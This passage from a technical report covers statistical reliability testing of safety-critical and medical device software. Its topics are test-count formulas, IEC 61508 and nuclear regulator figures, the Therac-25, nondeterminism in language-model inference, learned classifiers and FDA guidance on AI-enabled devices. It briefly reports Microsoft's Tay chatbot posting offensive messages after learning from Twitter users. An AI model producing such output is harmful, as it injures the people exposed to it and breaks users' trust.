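Good earlier evidence can therefore cut the testing needed by three quarters. Unlike a confidence level, the result is also a probability about this particular program. But it depends on the starting belief, and engineers who start at 5% need no test at all. The calculation also assumes that the good program never fails. If it failed once in 2,000 demands, the number of failure-free demands needed would rise from 747 to 1,494, because the two programs would be harder to tell apart.

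For an extreme claim, this reduction in test time is far too small. If the faulty program fails once in a billion hours, the engineers in the example need 747 million hours without a failure, or about 85,000 years of running one copy. The test would be feasible only if they were already almost as confident in the program as the test is meant to make them.

Process assurance could supply a starting belief about a program's reliability, but that belief is hard to quantify because data linking processes to failure rates are lacking. Littlewood adds that even with plenty of data, the manufacturer would know only the average failure rate of programs built with its process, and its new program could be better or worse.

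### Updates restart the count

Most reliability growth models assume that fixes work, but a fix may introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. For safety-critical software, Littlewood therefore considers it more cautious to count only the demands since the last change.

Daniels and Tudor apply the same rule to every change, unless the manufacturer can justify keeping the earlier results. They also limit the claim to the hardware used in the test. The FDA's recall data partly support this caution, since most of the defects came from later changes.

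Restarting creates a less obvious problem if the manufacturer keeps trying until a version passes. Suppose it tests five versions in turn, each of which fails on average once in 1,000 demands. Each has about a 5% chance of passing a 2,995-demand test by luck, so there is a 23% chance that at least one will pass. The manufacturer should therefore report the failed attempts along with the final result.

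Frequent updates also limit the reliability that hospital use can demonstrate. If hospitals use a function 1,000 times a day, detect every failure and find none, a version replaced after a year can support a claim of about one failure in 120,000 uses, but only at the end of that year. With monthly updates, each version can support only 1 in 10,000 by the time the manufacturer replaces it, and with weekly updates about 1 in 2,300.

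Automated tests in a laboratory avoid much of this difficulty. If each demand takes ten seconds, a computer can run 2,995 of them in a little over eight hours, so a manufacturer could repeat the test overnight for every release. Testing to support a claim of 1 in 10,000 would take three and a half days.

The manufacturer may be able to keep some of its old evidence after an update. If it was satisfied with the previous version, and a review leaves only a 10% chance that the update added a fault that shows up once in 1,000 demands, the Bayesian calculation again gives 747 failure-free demands. The manufacturer would have to justify the 10% through configuration control and impact analysis, which are parts of process assurance.

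### Aircraft and industrial systems

The aviation standard DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data such as the structure of the code or the rate at which engineers find defects. Daniels and Tudor quote its explanation that the available methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed". This does not rule out statistical testing, but such testing would be impractical anyway for a function allowed to fail only once in a billion flight hours.

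Littlewood criticises a similar explanation in DO-178B. He argues that if the standard sets no measurable target, its readers can only assume that its procedures are enough to achieve a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, and "highly recommends" it for validating the software aspects of a system at SIL 4, the highest of its four safety integrity levels. Its annex on failure-free use of existing software gives figures for each level. The annex is informative, so manufacturers do not have to follow it, and Ladkin finds it too brief for non-experts to apply successfully. He also notes that the standard sets numerical targets for complete safety functions and for random hardware failures, but not for software.

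Published versions of the annex's table differ by a factor of ten. Each level covers a tenfold band of failure probabilities. Daniels and Tudor reproduce figures for the strict end of each band, while Ladkin uses the lenient end. The direct calculation for 95% confidence gives:

| Level | Failure probability on demand | Failure-free demands, lenient to strict end | Failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours, lenient to strict end |
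|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 29 to 299 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | 300,000 to 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 299 to 2,995 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 million to 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 2,995 to 29,956 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ | 30 million to 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 29,956 to 299,572 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ | 300 million to 3 billion |

Daniels and Tudor's version also seems to contain a misprint. For continuous operation at SIL 1, it lists 3 million hours of testing at 95% confidence but only 460,000 hours at 99%. Higher confidence always takes more testing, and the second figure should be 4.6 million.

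### Nuclear protection systems

Reactor protection systems, like the one at Sizewell B, respond to separate and infrequent demands. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors test numbers for such systems in *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023). It asks for about 46,000 tests without a failure to show a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence. Around 7,000 would show the same probability with 50% confidence, which may be enough for a best estimate in a model of the whole plant.

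ONR strongly recommends statistical testing to show numerical reliability, but does not accept it as a replacement for process assurance. Operators must show both excellent development and independent checks of the finished system. Statistical testing can count towards either, but the case for the software relies mainly on non-statistical methods. In a common position published by ONR, nuclear regulators also state that assessors cannot limit themselves to testing the finished code. The FDA took much the same view in 2002.

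ONR also considers 1 in 10,000 the best claim that an operator can justify for any single computer-based safety system with current techniques. For stronger protection, it currently expects a simple, hardware-based second system. It accepts statistical testing only for systems that respond to demands, not for those that run continuously. Much of the work in statistical testing is specifying the tests and building the equipment to run them, and it can be hard to create an "oracle", a means of deciding whether each result is correct.

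The target for Sizewell B's main protection software was originally 1 in 10,000 but was relaxed to 1 in 1,000. Experts agreed that the evidence available before licensing supported only the weaker figure, and a review of the plant's safety case found that figure sufficient. According to Littlewood, engineers ran a test of 46,000 demands after licensing.

For a later reactor design, the UK EPR, the manufacturers EDF and AREVA first offered 5,000 tests on the protection equipment and suggested investigating up to 50,000 on a simulator. ONR replied in *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* that it still expected 50,000, on the final version of the software. At 99% confidence, 5,000 tests without a failure support a claim of only about one failure in 1,100 demands. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* then proposed 50,000 tests on the final release. The proposal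 excluded an operator interface that runs continuously, because statistical testing of it did not seem reasonably practical.

Some claims need far fewer tests. Engineers tested a data processing and control system at the Dungeness B power station 395 times without a failure. By the formula, this supports a failure probability of about 1 in 100 with 98% confidence.

### Therac-25 and numbers without data

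A reliability figure without evidence does harm. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes the manufacturer's safety analysis of the Therac-25 radiation machine, which used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to an accident. The manufacturer excluded remaining software errors from the analysis, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. Yet it put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying either number.

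Between 1985 and 1987, Therac-25 machines gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. If the manufacturer's failure estimate of 4 × 10⁻⁹ was meant as a probability per treatment, supporting it with 95% confidence would have required about 750 million treatments without a failure. The FDA's 2023 warning about unrealistically low estimates applies well to this case. But the problem was that no test supported the numbers, and a rule against all failure probabilities would also exclude those backed by testing.

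In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore, who worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, explains how a made-up figure can misdirect safety work. In his example, a system fails if its software and a mechanical backup both fail, or if a third component fails on its own. The backup has a 1 in 100 probability of failure, and the third component 1 in 100,000.

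| Failure probability given to the software | Software and backup both fail | Third component fails | Where improvement would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³¹ | 10⁻³³ | 0.00001 | Third component |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | Software or backup |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | Software or backup |

With the implausibly low figure, engineers would spend their effort on the third component, although the software and backup could be ten times more likely to cause an accident. Ashmore notes that an extremely high failure rate for software causes related problems. The last row assumes that the software always fails, as the FDA recommended for risk estimates in 2005. Engineers would then focus on the software and backup, as they should, but they would overestimate the danger a hundredfold and might add protection there that another part of the system needed more. Ashmore thinks that an estimate within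 a factor of ten would be enough for such decisions.

### Device functions within reach

Ashmore reports that an automated test system for a control algorithm ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, including checking every result. At that rate, a 32-core computer could complete the 4.61 million tests needed to claim a failure probability of one in a million, at 99% confidence, in less than eight minutes. This assumes that the engineers already have a realistic operational profile and a reliable oracle.

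Some functions have so few possible inputs that engineers can test them all. The pump's rate check compares one of 9,999 possible rates with a drug limit, which could also have 9,999 values. That makes about 100 million combinations, and the same computer could run them all in under three hours. If the function is deterministic and has no memory, these tests would show how the code handles every input, without an operational profile or a confidence level. They would not show that the drug limits were right, or that the pump's hardware ran the code as the test computer did.

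Modest reliability claims may still be feasible for functions with too many inputs to test them all. If the manufacturer of the drug-name display program in the earlier example accepted one wrong drug in 2,000 uses, 5,990 random uses without a failure would support that limit with 95% confidence. At ten seconds each, those uses would take about 17 hours. Similar testing could be feasible for dose calculators, alarm checks and other functions that answer one request at a time, as long as each request starts from a known state and the engineers can tell whether the answer is right.

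Software that runs continuously is much harder to test this way. To show that a pacemaker's program will fail in no more than one patient in 1,000 over ten years, its maker would need about 30,000 device-years without a failure. Tests before release cannot supply that much evidence in real time. Use by 30,000 patients would supply it in one year if the failure rate were constant, the maker detected every failure and nobody updated the program.

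Ashmore concludes that standards are unlikely to require numerical reliability claims, because the methods for supporting such claims do not suit every kind of software. But he warns that manufacturers who do only what a standard requires may miss chances to reduce risk where the methods would work.

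## What changes when software is learned from data

A learned component is a part of a program whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules that a programmer wrote. A computer trains the component by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until its outputs are close to the right answers for the training examples. A modern model has millions or billions of weights.

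Learning from data affects process assurance more than predictability, because nobody wrote down the rules that a learned component follows. Unpredictability is often given as the reason AI needs statistics where conventional software does not, but it does not reliably distinguish the two, since many learned components always give the same output for the same input and some conventional programs do not.

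### Learned is not the same as stochastic

A stochastic system can give different outputs for the same input and recorded state. Whether a system is stochastic and whether it is learned are separate questions:

| System | Learned? | Same input, same output? |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier with fixed weights | Yes | Yes, on the same hardware and software |
| Language model that samples its words | Yes | No |
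| Model that keeps learning in use | Yes | Only until its weights next change |
| Conventional program with random timing | No | Not always |

Suppose a classifier gives each mammogram a score between 0 and 1 and marks those above 0.5 as possible tumours. After training, the manufacturer fixes the weights. The classifier then does the same arithmetic on every image, so if it misses a tumour in one image, it will miss it every time a radiologist resubmits that image.

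A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two nurses who ask the same question may therefore get different answers.

A model that keeps learning may respond differently to the same image on Monday and Friday. It can still be strictly deterministic, because its weights are part of its internal state and they have changed in between. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from people on Twitter in 2016. Within a day it was posting offensive messages, and Microsoft shut it down.

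The conventional program might add up the radiation doses from 100 beams, with a separate processor core calculating the dose from each beam. If each core adds its result to the total as soon as it finishes, the order of the additions can vary between runs. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total, and a dose very close to a limit could pass on one run and fail on the next.

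### Wear and identical copies

Two of the three premises in the argument from determinism, that software does not wear out and that every copy is identical, also hold for the mammogram classifier. Its weights do not degrade with use, and a manufacturer can make exact copies of the file that contains them.

The classifier can still get worse in use if the images change, as they might when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts inviting younger women for screening. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* (Atmaca, Ul Islam and colleagues, 2026), which compares 76 standards and guidance documents with the European Union's medical device regulation, warns of such a decline. Statistically, the operational profile has changed, as it does when a hospital moves a pump from a general ward to intensive care. A nurse can see that a pump has moved, but a gradual change in the patients or the images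 may go unnoticed.

A model that keeps learning does not satisfy the second premise. If 59 hospitals install the same model and each copy learns from local patients, there will soon be 59 different models. Testing a sample of copies shows almost nothing about a conventional program, but here it would show how much the copies vary. The results would be out of date as soon as the models learned more.

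Identical copies are also hard to guarantee when a device sends its requests to a model on another company's computers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud providers may replace a model without notice and keep its name. A manufacturer that tested the old version would have no evidence about the new one, and might not know about the change.

### Sampling

The third premise, that the same input and state always give the same result, fails for a language model that samples its tokens (words or parts of words). A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the sampling favours likely tokens. At a temperature of T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most likely token.

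Suppose a model that drafts infusion orders must choose between two units, one of which is right. It gives the right unit a probability of 0.9 for a common prescription but only 0.4 for an unusual one.

| | Wrong unit at temperature 1 | Wrong unit at temperature 0.5 | Wrong unit at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common prescription | 10% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Unusual prescription | 60% | 69% | 100% |

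Lowering the temperature makes the output more repeatable in both rows, but more accurate only in the first. The overall effect depends on the operational profile. If nine in ten prescriptions are common, changing the temperature from 1 to 0 reduces the failure probability from 15% to 10%. If only half are common, the same change increases the failure probability from 35% to 50%.

Developers can also make sampling repeatable without changing the probabilities. Computers normally generate "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Fixing the seed would leave the wrong unit just as likely across many prescriptions, but each prescription would get the same answer every time.

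### Numerical differences

Even with the temperature at 0, a language model may give different answers to the same question. This is because rounding can make the result of a calculation depend on the order of its steps. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding the first sum removes the 0.1. If it first subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

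Horace He and his colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab investigated this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). In one demonstration, they added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

According to He's team, the calculations that produce a language model's answer hardly ever combine numbers in the order that a graphics processor's cores happen to finish, unlike those in the radiation example. The team therefore found the usual explanation, that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, to be wrong for language models. When they multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor, every result was identical to the last digit.

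The real cause was other users' requests, which the server handles together in a batch. The fastest way to add up a long list of numbers depends on the size of the batch. When the batch is large, each core can do a whole sum for one request. When it is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and combines the parts. The order of the additions therefore depends on how busy the server is, and so does the rounding. The differences are tiny, but when two words are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the text then continues from a different word.

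To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and the other eight with "New York City".

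The fix was to make the software add the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, although the team had done little to speed up the new code.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the seed controls the random choice of words, while the order of the additions affects the probabilities used in that choice. A manufacturer that wants repeatable output from a sampling model therefore needs to fix both.

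Researchers have since looked for methods that need less computation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a project called LLM-42, which generates text in the ordinary way. When a request needs a repeatable answer, LLM-42 also checks the text and redoes any parts that fail. The paper concludes that exact repeatability is a solvable engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit of large models.

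### Repeatability and accuracy

The Feynman experiment did not measure accuracy. Queens is part of New York City, so neither text was wrong where they first differed. If the model had given a wrong date of birth, the fix would have produced the same wrong date 1,000 times.

Rounding differences in a model's calculations can change whether it answers a particular question correctly. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the batch size, or the number or version of the graphics processors, can change a model's responses significantly. The effect was strongest in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, because a small rounding difference early in the chain can lead to different steps and a different answer. A manufacturer should therefore test a model on the same kind of system hospitals will use. But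 these differences can also turn wrong answers into right ones, and removing them does not add to what the model has learned.

Repeatable output is still useful because an engineer can reproduce a dangerous answer while investigating it. This is often impossible with a timing fault in a conventional program. Regression tests are also easier to interpret when any change in the output must come from a change in the system. But varying output is not the main obstacle to trusting a model if the manufacturer can make it fully repeatable with some extra computing time and it still gives the wrong unit for unusual prescriptions.

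### The average of p(x)

The mathematics of failure on demand needs only a small extension to cover stochastic software. Let p(x) be the chance that the system fails on input x, and Q(x) the probability of that input in the operational profile. The overall failure probability is the average of p(x), weighted by how often each input occurs:

P(failure) = the sum of Q(x) × p(x) over every input x.

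For a deterministic program, p(x) is always 0 or 1, so the sum reduces to Q(F), the total probability of the inputs that fail. This also holds for the mammogram classifier, since learning its behaviour from data does not change the formula. For a language model that samples its words, p(x) can be anything from 0 to 1.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses a measure of this kind for learned classifiers, the probability of misclassification per random input. The paper argues that machine learning needs probabilistic claims because it increases "apparent non-determinism". That reason is weak for a classifier with fixed weights, which is deterministic. A better reason is that nobody can list the images the classifier will get wrong.

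*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version of the method, which divides the possible inputs into small cells. For each cell, engineers estimate how often the classifier is wrong and how often inputs from that cell occur in use, then combine these estimates into an overall error rate. Suppose 95% of mammograms fall in cells with an error rate of 1%, and the other 5%, from women with very dense breast tissue, fall in cells with an error rate of 20%. The overall rate is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0195, or about 2%, and the mammograms of very dense tissue account for just over half of the errors.

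### One hundred prompts, thirty runs each

Two language models with the same overall failure probability can behave very differently. Suppose one model always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, while another has a 1% chance of failing on each prompt. Both have an overall failure probability of 1%.

An engineer draws 100 prompts at random from the operational profile and runs each one 30 times, for a total of 3,000 runs. The first model will show no failures if none of the 100 prompts is among the 1% it cannot handle. The chance of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Repeating the prompts does not change that chance, because a prompt that succeeds once will succeed all 30 times.

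If the engineer treats the 3,000 runs as independent trials, the success-run formula gives 95% confidence that the failure probability is no more than 3/3,000, or 0.1%. But the engineer has only 100 independent trials, which support a limit of about 3%. The model's true failure probability is 1%, and the procedure would wrongly pass such a model 37% of the time instead of the intended less than 5%.

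The second model would almost certainly fail the same test. Its chance of getting through 3,000 runs is 0.99³⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 12 trillion. Many real models probably lie somewhere between the two, so the table also includes one that fails half the time on 2% of prompts:

| Model, each with a 1% failure probability | Chance of no failures: 100 prompts, one run each | 100 prompts, 30 runs each | 3,000 prompts, one run each |
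|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails on 1% of prompts | 37% | 37% | 1 in 12 trillion |
| Fails half the time on 2% of prompts | 37% | 13% | 1 in 12 trillion |
| Fails 1% of the time on every prompt | 37% | 1 in 12 trillion | 1 in 12 trillion |

When the engineer runs each prompt only once, all three models have the same chance of passing. Each run is then a new draw from the operational profile and has a 1% chance of failing, whether the randomness comes from the prompt or from the sampling of words. The success-run formula therefore also applies to stochastic software, as long as the engineer draws a new prompt for every trial and the other conditions hold.

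This is the same mistake as testing 59 pumps with one script, but it is harder to notice. The pumps all behave identically, so an engineer can see that the extra results add nothing. A language model may make the same medical error in 30 answers but word each one differently, which makes each answer look like new evidence.

Repeated runs do help show what kind of failure has occurred. If an engineer reruns a failed prompt 30 times, the first model will fail every time, while the second will probably not fail again. The kind of failure affects what the manufacturer can do about it. Running each prompt three times and using the answer that at least two runs agree on does not help the first model, but it reduces the second model's failure probability from 1% to no more than about 1 in 3,400, if the runs are independent.

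The first model's failures may all affect the same small group, such as people with a rare condition, and a patient in that group would get the wrong answer every time, whereas with the second model every patient has a small chance of a bad answer each time.

### No complete specification

Process assurance depends on a specification, such as the rule that the pump must refuse any rate above the drug's limit. Nobody can write a rule of this kind for what a tumour looks like. If someone could, a programmer could turn it into code and training would be unnecessary. The manufacturer instead has a set of examples, such as mammograms that radiologists have marked or for which a biopsy settled the question. The examples give the right answer for those images but not for any others. Bloomfield and Rushby expect specifications to be missing for most machine-learning components, and note that reviewers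 can do little to inspect the models that training produces.

The manufacturer can still write a requirement for the classifier as a whole, such as finding at least 90% of cancers while raising a false alarm on no more than 10% of healthy women. An engineer can verify this only by measuring rates on a sample. The classifier's most important requirement is already a claim about failure probability, which is a claim the manufacturer can choose whether to make for the pump's software.

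Language models are even harder to test. In a later paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby point out that for many of the office tasks these models are given, it is not easy to specify a correct answer or check for one. Two doctors, for example, may disagree about whether a summary of a patient's history omits something important.

### Weights, reviews and coverage

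The code that runs the mammogram classifier can be as short as the pump's rate check:

```
score = network(image, weights)
if score > 0.5:
    show "Possible tumour"
else:
    show "No tumour found"
```

A colleague can review these lines and might notice, for example, that the screen shows nothing when the image file is damaged. But the lines contain almost nothing about tumours, because that information is in the weights. A reviewer can spot a wrong limit in the pump's program by reading the number, but a single weight has no meaning on its own. If there are 25 million weights, reading them all at one per second would take more than nine months, and the reviewer still would not know what the classifier does.

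Code coverage has the same problem. Testing the software with two mammograms, one scoring above 0.5 and one below, runs every line and takes both branches, so the team could report full statement and branch coverage. It could report the same coverage with random weights, provided that one image still scored on each side of 0.5.

Engineers can look for something like branches inside the network. Many networks contain units that pass on a signal only if it is above zero, so each unit is either on or off for a given image. A network with 1,000 such units has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on-off combinations, a number with 302 digits. Researchers have developed coverage measures for neural networks, some of which account for how likely different inputs are. But in 2021, Dong and colleagues found that all existing methods of this sort aimed to find as many failures as possible rather than estimate how often the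 network would fail in use.

These failures are often adversarial examples, inputs that the classifier gets wrong even though they differ only very slightly from one it gets right. A change too small for a radiologist to see might make the classifier label a scan with a possible tumour as clear. Boundary-value tests work for the pump because testers know that the boundary is at 20.0 millilitres per hour. Nobody knows where the classifier's boundary is, and it runs through a space with as many dimensions as the image has pixels.

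### Expected errors

When a conventional program fails, the manufacturer looks for the fault and corrects it. The manufacturer aims for a program with no known faults that matter, even if it never fully achieves this.

When a manufacturer releases a classifier that finds 90% of cancers, it knows the classifier will miss the other 10%. A missed tumour may be a sign of a problem with the data, for example if most of the misses come from one model of scanner. It may also be one of the expected errors, with no line of code to correct. The failure is still systematic, because the same image will produce it again, but an engineer cannot work out what to change by examining the image or the weights.

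Developers use further training to suppress harmful and useless output from language models, but Bloomfield and Rushby believe this will always be imperfect because there are huge numbers of defects that are each rare. The IBM data that Littlewood cites show that conventional software can also contain many rare faults, but a programmer who finds one can usually remove it without changing the rest of the program.

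### Retraining

In the example of the pump's limits for newborns, an engineer could trace the effect of the change to a single line and write a test for it. Retraining can change all of a model's weights at once, and each weight can affect the result for any image. Suppose a manufacturer adds mammograms from a new scanner to its training data and compares the two versions on the same 10,000 test images:

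| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,350 | 150 | 9,500 |
| Old version wrong | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The new version makes 400 errors instead of 500, but it gets 150 images wrong that the old version got right. These images may have nothing to do with the new scanner, and no impact analysis could have predicted which ones they would be. The manufacturer can find such errors only by testing, so it cannot find those on images outside the test set.

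Retraining strengthens the argument for restarting the count of failure-free demands after each change, because it usually leaves no unchanged code that could justify keeping some of the old evidence.

A model that keeps learning in use changes without anyone deciding to change it. Atmaca and colleagues found that the EU's device regulation is written for products that stay the same after certification, and has no explicit provision for approving or monitoring models that continue to learn. They expect some manufacturers to freeze their models as a result, and worry that this may hinder innovation. Freezing also ensures that the model in the hospital remains the one the manufacturer tested, an advantage they do not discuss.

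### What remains checkable

Process assurance does not disappear when software learns from data. The code around the model is ordinary software, and much of the training process leaves records that an inspector can examine. For the mammogram classifier, with invented details, the record might be:

| Item | Content | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The classifier misses a cancer and treatment starts late | Whether the risk analysis covers it |
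| Requirement | Find at least 90% of cancers confirmed by biopsy | Whether the test measured this |
| Training data | Version 3.2, 40,000 mammograms from 12 hospitals | Where the images came from and which patients they show |
| Labels | Two radiologists per image, with a third if they disagree | Instructions, qualifications and disagreements |
| Training | Code version, settings and seed | Whether the team can repeat the training |
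| Model | Weights file, version 7 | Whether hospitals have the same file |
| Test data | 5,000 mammograms from three other hospitals | Whether any patient also appears in the training data |

The last check can uncover a serious mistake. If images of the same woman are in both the training data and the test data, the classifier may do well on the test because its training in effect included the answer. Atmaca and colleagues warn that manufacturers may overestimate a model's performance if they test it only on the data they trained it on. Finding such an overlap requires a list of patients but no understanding of the model's weights.

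*Navigating the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes a similar record for learned systems that inspect Class III medical devices for visible defects during production. Its "Dataset Specification Sheet" would include the version and storage location of the data, the number of images in each class, the camera settings, the instructions for labelling the images, and known sources of bias. The proposal applies only to models that do not change in use.

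Choosing the training data also gives developers some control over what a model does, according to Bloomfield and Rushby. If the classifier performs badly on dense breast tissue, the manufacturer can collect more images of it. That is less precise than editing a line of code, and the manufacturer must test the model again to find out whether it has worked.

Standards bodies are mostly putting material on AI into separate documents. Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* reports on a webinar in which Christian Kaestner, who is helping to draft the second edition of IEC 62304, said that AI will deliberately not be a significant part of it. The draft does add requirements for planning the use of AI. It would also require manufacturers to control whatever they need to recreate the software. Kaestner's examples were compilers, test tools and source code. For a learned component, the list would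 logically also include the training data, the training settings and the random seed.

The committee responsible for the standard began several AI projects in 2023 and planned the first publications for 2026, according to its business plan (IEC, 2026). *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (IEC, 2026), since published, describes how to manage the data for such devices in a way that auditors can check. In June, ISO (2026) published guidance on applying its risk management standard to machine learning, including the risks from data, bias, training and testing. The guidance does not apply to devices that use large language models or other generative AI, so makers of those devices have less guidance.

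These records have the same weakness as other process evidence, to a greater degree. Good records of a conventional program at least show that people understood the design and checked it, while those of a learned component show only that people handled the data carefully and can identify the model they tested. Two teams could train on the same images and keep equally good records, yet end up with classifiers that miss different tumours because they started from different random seeds.

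Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers can assure traditional software because they know exactly how it works, but they lack this knowledge for machine learning. They therefore recommend treating a learned component as an untrusted black box and using something else to check its output while it runs. If a learned model suggested infusion rates, for example, the pump's conventional rate check could refuse any rate above the drug's limit, and the manufacturer could assure that check in the usual way.

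The check would not catch every error. If a patient needed 15.0 millilitres per hour and the model suggested 2.0, the pump would accept the lower rate. For the mammogram classifier, a conventional program has no simple rule to apply, because the classifier was built to do a task for which nobody could write one. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the check may then have to use AI too, of a different design from the first. The manufacturer would have to show that the two models rarely miss the same tumours, and separately written conventional programs have tended to fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

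## How regulators assess AI-enabled devices

A manufacturer can measure how often its classifier finds a tumour, even though nobody can describe what every tumour looks like. The FDA asks for such measurements of learned components and still expects the usual development records for the software around them. It was already moving towards this approach in 1999.

### Neural networks in 1999

The 1999 guidance on off-the-shelf software also covers AI, such as a commercially available neural network that a manufacturer builds into a device to recognise patterns. The FDA wrote that this network would need "extensive validation" in a device that screened Pap smears, helped radiologists read images or analysed heart traces, but might need less rigorous documentation in a device that did less critical work with recordings of brain activity.

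The example gives no sample size or error rate. The FDA reasoned as it did for Windows in a corneal topographer, where the amount of evidence depended on the possible harm.

In a separate passage on AI, the FDA comes closer to asking for statistics. The passage describes systems that estimate the probability of disease from clinical findings, which might lead a doctor to order a biopsy. The FDA wanted manufacturers to test the effects of the recommendations, including indirect effects such as a patient missing a test or treatment. False alarms lead to unnecessary biopsies, and missed disease leads to missed treatment. The obvious way to test for either error is to count how often it occurs in a group of patients.

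The FDA had exempted laboratory information systems from premarket notification since 1988, but the exemption did not apply to AI or other algorithms that assigned a probability of diagnosis to guide treatment or further tests.

### The 2025 draft guidance

FDA's most detailed advice on AI is its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It defines an AI-enabled device as one with at least one function that uses an AI model, and a model as a mathematical construct that makes an inference or prediction from new data. The definition does not depend on whether the output varies, so it covers both the mammogram classifier and a language model.

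The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, for documents that the agency publishes if it has the resources. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA has since made it a top priority for the 12 months from October 2026. Manufacturers do not have to follow a draft, but the FDA based this one on its experience reviewing AI-enabled devices, so it is a reasonable guide to what reviewers look for.

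Much of the draft builds on the ordinary software rules. The FDA refers manufacturers to its 2023 premarket guidance for the software as a whole, and suggests they reuse records from their quality systems, such as those on design validation and change approval. It also asks them to explain how the AI functions interact with the rest of the device.

The statistical part begins with the test data, which must be independent of the data developers used to build the model. AI developers often use "validation" to mean tuning during training. To avoid confusion, the FDA asks manufacturers not to use the word that way in their submissions.

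Scores from tuning are too high because the developers keep whichever version scores best. Suppose they compare 20 versions of the mammogram classifier on 100 cancers, and every version has a true sensitivity of 90%. If the versions make their errors independently, the best one will typically find about 95 of the 100 cancers by luck. On new images, it will find about 90% of cancers.

The manufacturer also needs a reference standard, the method that determines the correct answer for each test case. Finding one is the same problem as finding an oracle for a conventional program. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, but doctors do not take biopsies from women who seem healthy, so the manufacturer may have to wait a year or more to see whether a cancer appears. If it relies on radiologists instead, the test will not count the classifier's misses when the radiologists overlook the same faint tumours.

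### Sensitivity, specificity and their intervals

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the device correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the device correctly clears. Both come from a sample, so each needs a confidence interval, a range of true values that are reasonably compatible with the result. For a classifier that finds 90% of the cancers in its test, the interval depends on how many cancers there were:

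| Cancers in the test | Cancers found | 95% interval for sensitivity | Women to screen, if 1 in 200 has cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 82.6% to 94.5% | 20,000 |
| 400 | 360 | 86.7% to 92.6% | 80,000 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88.0% to 91.7% | 200,000 |

The last column shows why manufacturers often collect known cancers from hospital archives instead of screening women until they have enough. This can still give a fair estimate of sensitivity if the archived cancers resemble those in ordinary screening. But the test contains far too many cancers to show directly what share of the classifier's alarms would be correct in ordinary screening.

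Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* lists other measures in the draft, including the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. It summarises how well the scores separate the two groups, but a hospital that wants to know how many cancers the device will miss needs the sensitivity at the threshold in use.

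The FDA also wants results for subgroups, such as patients of different ages or those examined with different equipment. It describes AI bias as a tendency to produce incorrect results "in a systematic, but sometimes unforeseeable way". In 1999 the agency treated the systematic nature of software failures as a reason not to use statistics, but in the 2025 draft it treats systematic errors as a reason to collect more statistics, because an average over all patients can hide a group for whom the device works badly. For example, a model may have learned features of one scanner or hospital, as the trade publication MedTech Dive explains in its report on the draft.

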